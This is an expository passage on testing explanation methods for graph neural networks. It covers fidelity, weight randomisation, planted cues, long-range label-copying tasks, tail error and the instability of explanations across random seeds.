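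In the first model, keeping only the first word at b would give a fidelity of about 0.96, compared with 0.82 for keeping nothing. In the second model, keeping nothing would give 0.99, because the third word nearly always appears somewhere near t when words are random. High fidelity is therefore informative only if an empty explanation scores clearly lower. Zorro also keeps every selected word at every selected node, so it can't show that one word matters at b and another at t. It doesn't show whether a word supports or opposes the prediction either.

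Funke and colleagues also retrained a GCN on Cora using only the ten words that Zorro had selected most often. Its accuracy was 0.72, compared with 0.79 when it used all 1,433 words. Those ten words evidently contain much of the information about the classes, though a retrained network may use them differently from the original.

The reweighting after the deletion of *a* showed that a change can clearly affect the output without isolating the cause. *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proves that an explanation can contain confounders, which affect both the suspected cause and the outcome. For the same paper, ten people rated explanations of predictions on Cora. They found a part more convincing as a cause when removing it changed the prediction more, but a large effect doesn't rule out a confounder.

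### Randomising the weights

An explanation of what a model has learned should change when random weights replace the trained ones. To test this, the researcher keeps the graph and words fixed, draws new weights, recomputes the scores and compares the rankings, preferably for several draws. In the linear example, the random-walk scores and the ranking by gradient size stay the same for any weights except all zeros. The contributions do change; with w = (−1, 2, 1), the contribution of b falls from 21/36 to zero, and a becomes the largest contributor with 20/36. Passing this test is a minimum requirement, since a list of random numbers would also pass.

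Funke and colleagues ran an experiment close to this one. They trained a GCN on a graph of two communities with five-node, house-shaped patterns attached, to predict each node's community and position. They saved the network at several stages of training and explained its predictions for the house nodes. The table gives the precision, the share of nodes in the explanation that belong to the correct house. After one pass through the training data, the weights were still essentially random.

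| Method | After 1 pass | After 200 passes | After 2,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Input times gradient | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| PGMExplainer | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Zorro, threshold 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

The plain gradient was more precise at locating the house with random weights than with trained ones. This fits the random-walk theorem, which assumes that all routes are equally likely to be active, because that assumption is more plausible before training. It also fits the success of the three-step walk that Pereira and colleagues used as a baseline on the same type of graph.

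Zorro's explanations clearly depended on training. Its initial score of zero may mean the untrained network gave nearly every input the same class, in which case almost any selection would preserve the prediction. The experiment compares precision rather than the scores themselves, so it doesn't show how much each method's ranking changed.

### Planted answers that the model may not need

Planting a cue in the training data tests an explanation only if the model has to use that cue. After 200 training passes, the network could not yet distinguish the nodes of the planted house from the rest of the graph, but 92% of the nodes in Zorro's explanations belonged to the house. Funke and colleagues conclude that the network only had to distinguish the two communities, which it could do from two of the node features. An explanation made up of house nodes therefore matches the planted answer but may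 be wrong about what the model used.

*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Betala and Agarwal, 2026) uses synthetic datasets that make it harder for a network to avoid using the planted cue. Each dataset has 750 graphs, half of which contain a particular pattern, either triangles or pentagons. The other half are similar graphs with one edge removed from each triangle or pentagon. A network can't easily tell the two halves apart by their general appearance, although the graphs without the pattern have slightly fewer edges.

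The same paper argues that high fidelity doesn't show whether an explanation has found the true cause of a label. Zhang and colleagues propose retraining a network while penalising its sensitivity to nodes outside the explanation. They then measure how much more accurate the retrained network is than an ordinary one on graphs that differ from the training data, such as heavier molecules.

This score measures whether the explanation identifies useful features, not whether the original model used them. If the model relied on a misleading cue, a correct explanation would identify that cue, and the retrained network would probably do badly on the new graphs.

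### Copying a label past distractors

Marked PathCopy, one of Bianchi's controlled tasks, has a cue that the model can't do without. Each graph is a line of nodes. The source node has a marker and one of five labels, and the query node has a different marker. The model must predict the source's label at the query. Three distractor nodes have labels unrelated to the answer, and 3 to 10 blank nodes lengthen the line. The nodes have no identifiers or positions, so to do better than the 20% expected by chance, a model must identify the marked source and carry its label to the query.

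Bianchi trained the models on 5,000 graphs with the source 2 to 10 hops from the query, and tested them at distances up to 40 hops. Eight of the nine graph networks learned the task, with at least 99.6% accuracy on new graphs at every distance used in training. The ninth, SONAR, stayed at 20%, as did a control model that ignored the links. The table shows the eight networks' results at greater distances, averaged over five training runs. The last column shows how often the prediction matched the new label after Bianchi changed the source's label.

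| Model | Reach | Accuracy, 15 hops | Accuracy, 20 hops | Matches changed label, 15 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphGPS | whole graph | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GRIT | whole graph | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tikhonov | whole graph | 97.7% | 30.1% | 98.3% |
| Stable-ChebNet | 20 hops | 99.7% | 95.4% | 99.8% |
| MP-SSM | 20 hops | 20.0% | 21.1% | 21.2% |
| A-DGN | 20 hops | 20.0% | 20.1% | 20.0% |
| GatedGCN | 20 hops | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
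| AMP | 20 hops | 19.5% | 19.6% | 20.1% |

Four models failed at a distance well within their reach, although they had copied labels almost perfectly over 10 hops. Changing the inputs shows that they failed in different ways. At 15 hops, GatedGCN and AMP never changed their predictions when the source's label changed. MP-SSM responded mostly to the wrong labelled nodes, changing its prediction in only 2.5% of cases when the source's label changed, but in 51% of cases when Bianchi changed the distractors' labels.

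To test whether the larger graphs were the problem, Bianchi moved the query to 2 to 10 hops from the source without changing the size of the graph. All eight models then copied the label correctly, so the cause was distance. GatedGCN, AMP and A-DGN failed in the same way at 15 and 20 hops when trained with another configuration that also did well on the validation data.

A distance profile could miss the kind of error that MP-SSM made, because it groups a distractor with the source when both are equally far from the query. Bianchi warns that a matching profile doesn't guarantee the correct nodes or features, so he adds these tests on individual inputs.

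A separate experiment with simpler models shows that what a model could compute doesn't determine what it learns. Two of these models combined up to 20 rounds of neighbour mixing and could represent exactly the same functions, but one used Chebyshev polynomials and the other used ordinary powers. Both did well at the trained distances, but at 20 hops the Chebyshev version was 99.7% accurate and the other was 19.3% accurate. Bianchi also tested the Chebyshev version at 20 hops by varying the distractors and, separately, the source label. It answered correctly in 99.8% of cases in both tests.

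### Failures that an average hides

In Marked PathCopy, losing the distant source makes the answer wrong, so the failure is obvious. The failure is less obvious when many distant nodes each have a small effect. In Bianchi's ResolventCopy task, each node starts with random numbers, and its target output combines all nodes' numbers with weights that fall slowly with distance.

In the long-range version of this task, the Chebyshev model had an average squared error of only 2.75% relative to the size of the target, even though it had no response beyond its 20-hop limit and so missed the whole distant part of the target. That part accounts for less than 2% of the squared response, but in an accurate model, nodes more than 20 hops away had about 13% of the influence on a node at the end of the line. Their influence counts for less in the average squared error because squaring shrinks small values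 relative to large ones.

Bianchi therefore measures the tail error, which covers only the response to nodes beyond a chosen distance:

$$E_{\text{tail}}=\frac{\text{squared difference between the model's and the target's responses}}{\text{squared size of the target's response}}$$

The tail error is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 for a model that doesn't respond to the distant nodes at all. The Chebyshev model scored 1.000. A reference model scored 0.00002, which confirms that the measure can detect success, but this model already contained the exact weighting rule used to make the targets.

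A model can also respond to distant nodes and still predict poorly. RangeProfileCopy, a similar task on lines and ladder-shaped graphs, requires the model to give each node the right weight. On its long-range version, 38.5% of GraphGPS's influence came from more than 20 hops away, while Stable-ChebNet had none from that far. Yet GraphGPS had a relative squared error of 0.265, compared with 0.023 for Stable-ChebNet. Relying on too much of the graph can also reduce accuracy. Tikhonov was the most accurate model on that task but the least accurate of the nine graph networks when the task required only an average over nodes within two hops.

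Average error can also mislead on real data. Bianchi trained nine networks to predict the electric charge of each atom in a molecule. He then found pairs of atoms in different molecules whose surroundings were identical within two, three or four bonds, and tested whether the networks could identify the atom with the larger charge. A model that uses only the matched surroundings must predict the same charge for both atoms, so it scores 50%. Accuracy above 50% therefore means that information from the rest of the molecule improved the predictions.

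With the complete molecules, eight networks scored between 57% and 69%, and the other, a three-layer GatedGCN, scored 51%. Its average error over all atoms was 0.0069, lower than the errors of four networks that did use the rest of the molecule (0.0077 to 0.0090). Choosing a model by average error might therefore favor one that largely ignores distant atoms. The result is based on 240 pairs and doesn't show which distant atoms or bonds the other networks used.

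### The right nodes with the wrong class

A network can also use suitable nodes and still misclassify them. On PubMed, Funke and colleagues compared each target's class with the classes of the nodes in its explanation, once using the true classes and once using the predicted classes.

For some misclassified targets, most nodes in the explanation belonged to the target's true class, but the network's predictions for those nodes differed from its prediction for the target. In two architectures, some misclassified targets had the same true class as the nodes in their explanations, and the network gave them all the same wrong class. Funke and colleagues conclude that in these cases the network based its decision on the right nodes but misclassified the whole group.

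A high same-class share therefore doesn't rule out an error. Plots of all the targets show that such errors occur, but without a count they don't show how common the errors are. The network also classified some targets correctly even though it gave wrong labels to the nodes in their explanations.

### Perfect accuracy with changing explanations

High accuracy doesn't show which features a model uses. In *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026) trained graph neural networks to distinguish Erdős–Rényi from Barabási–Albert random graphs. An Erdős–Rényi graph links nodes at random, while a Barabási–Albert graph grows by adding nodes that tend to link to well-connected ones, which produces hubs.

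Each node had four features: its number of links, the average number of links of its neighbours, its clustering coefficient (the share of pairs of its neighbours that are linked) and its core number (the highest k for which it belongs to a group of nodes that each have at least k links within the group). Three architectures with one to four layers all reached 100% accuracy. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov then used GNNExplainer to score the features.

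The researchers expected a node's number of links to matter most, because its distribution is the main difference between the two kinds of graph. But in most of the neural networks, the neighbours' average number of links or the core number scored as high or higher. The scores also changed with the number of layers, the length of the hidden vectors and the random seed. Only the clustering coefficient had consistently low scores. The scores varied even more when the researchers repeated the experiment on randomly rewired versions of four real-world networks, although the models again had perfect accuracy.

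The disagreement with theory is weak evidence against the explanations. If each new node in a Barabási–Albert graph arrives with three links, almost every node has a core number of 3. In an Erdős–Rényi graph with the same number of links, core numbers vary and are often higher. A network could therefore separate the two kinds of graph perfectly by core number, without using the number of links.

The variation between random seeds is harder to dismiss, but Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov acknowledge that it has two possible causes. The networks may really use different features, like the two models in the example, or GNNExplainer may give different scores for the same network. Running GNNExplainer several times on one trained network would show how much of the variation comes from its search. Changing each feature in turn would then test whether the network responds to those with high scores.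 Either way, a feature that scores highly in one network may not matter in another that is just as accurate.

### When a score without features is enough

Random-walk scores can answer some questions about influence that don't concern particular features. For example, if someone wants to know which documents could affect t most if their words changed, but doesn't know which words will change, the scores rank the documents correctly for both models. The same change in a word can still have a larger effect in the first model because its weights are larger.

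We can also answer questions about a model's reach without knowing which features it uses. Stable-ChebNet's accuracy on Marked PathCopy fell from 95% at 20 hops to 20% at 21 hops because it can't receive information from more than 20 hops away. The number of layers also explains why the three-layer GatedGCN could not distinguish atoms whose surroundings matched within three or four bonds.
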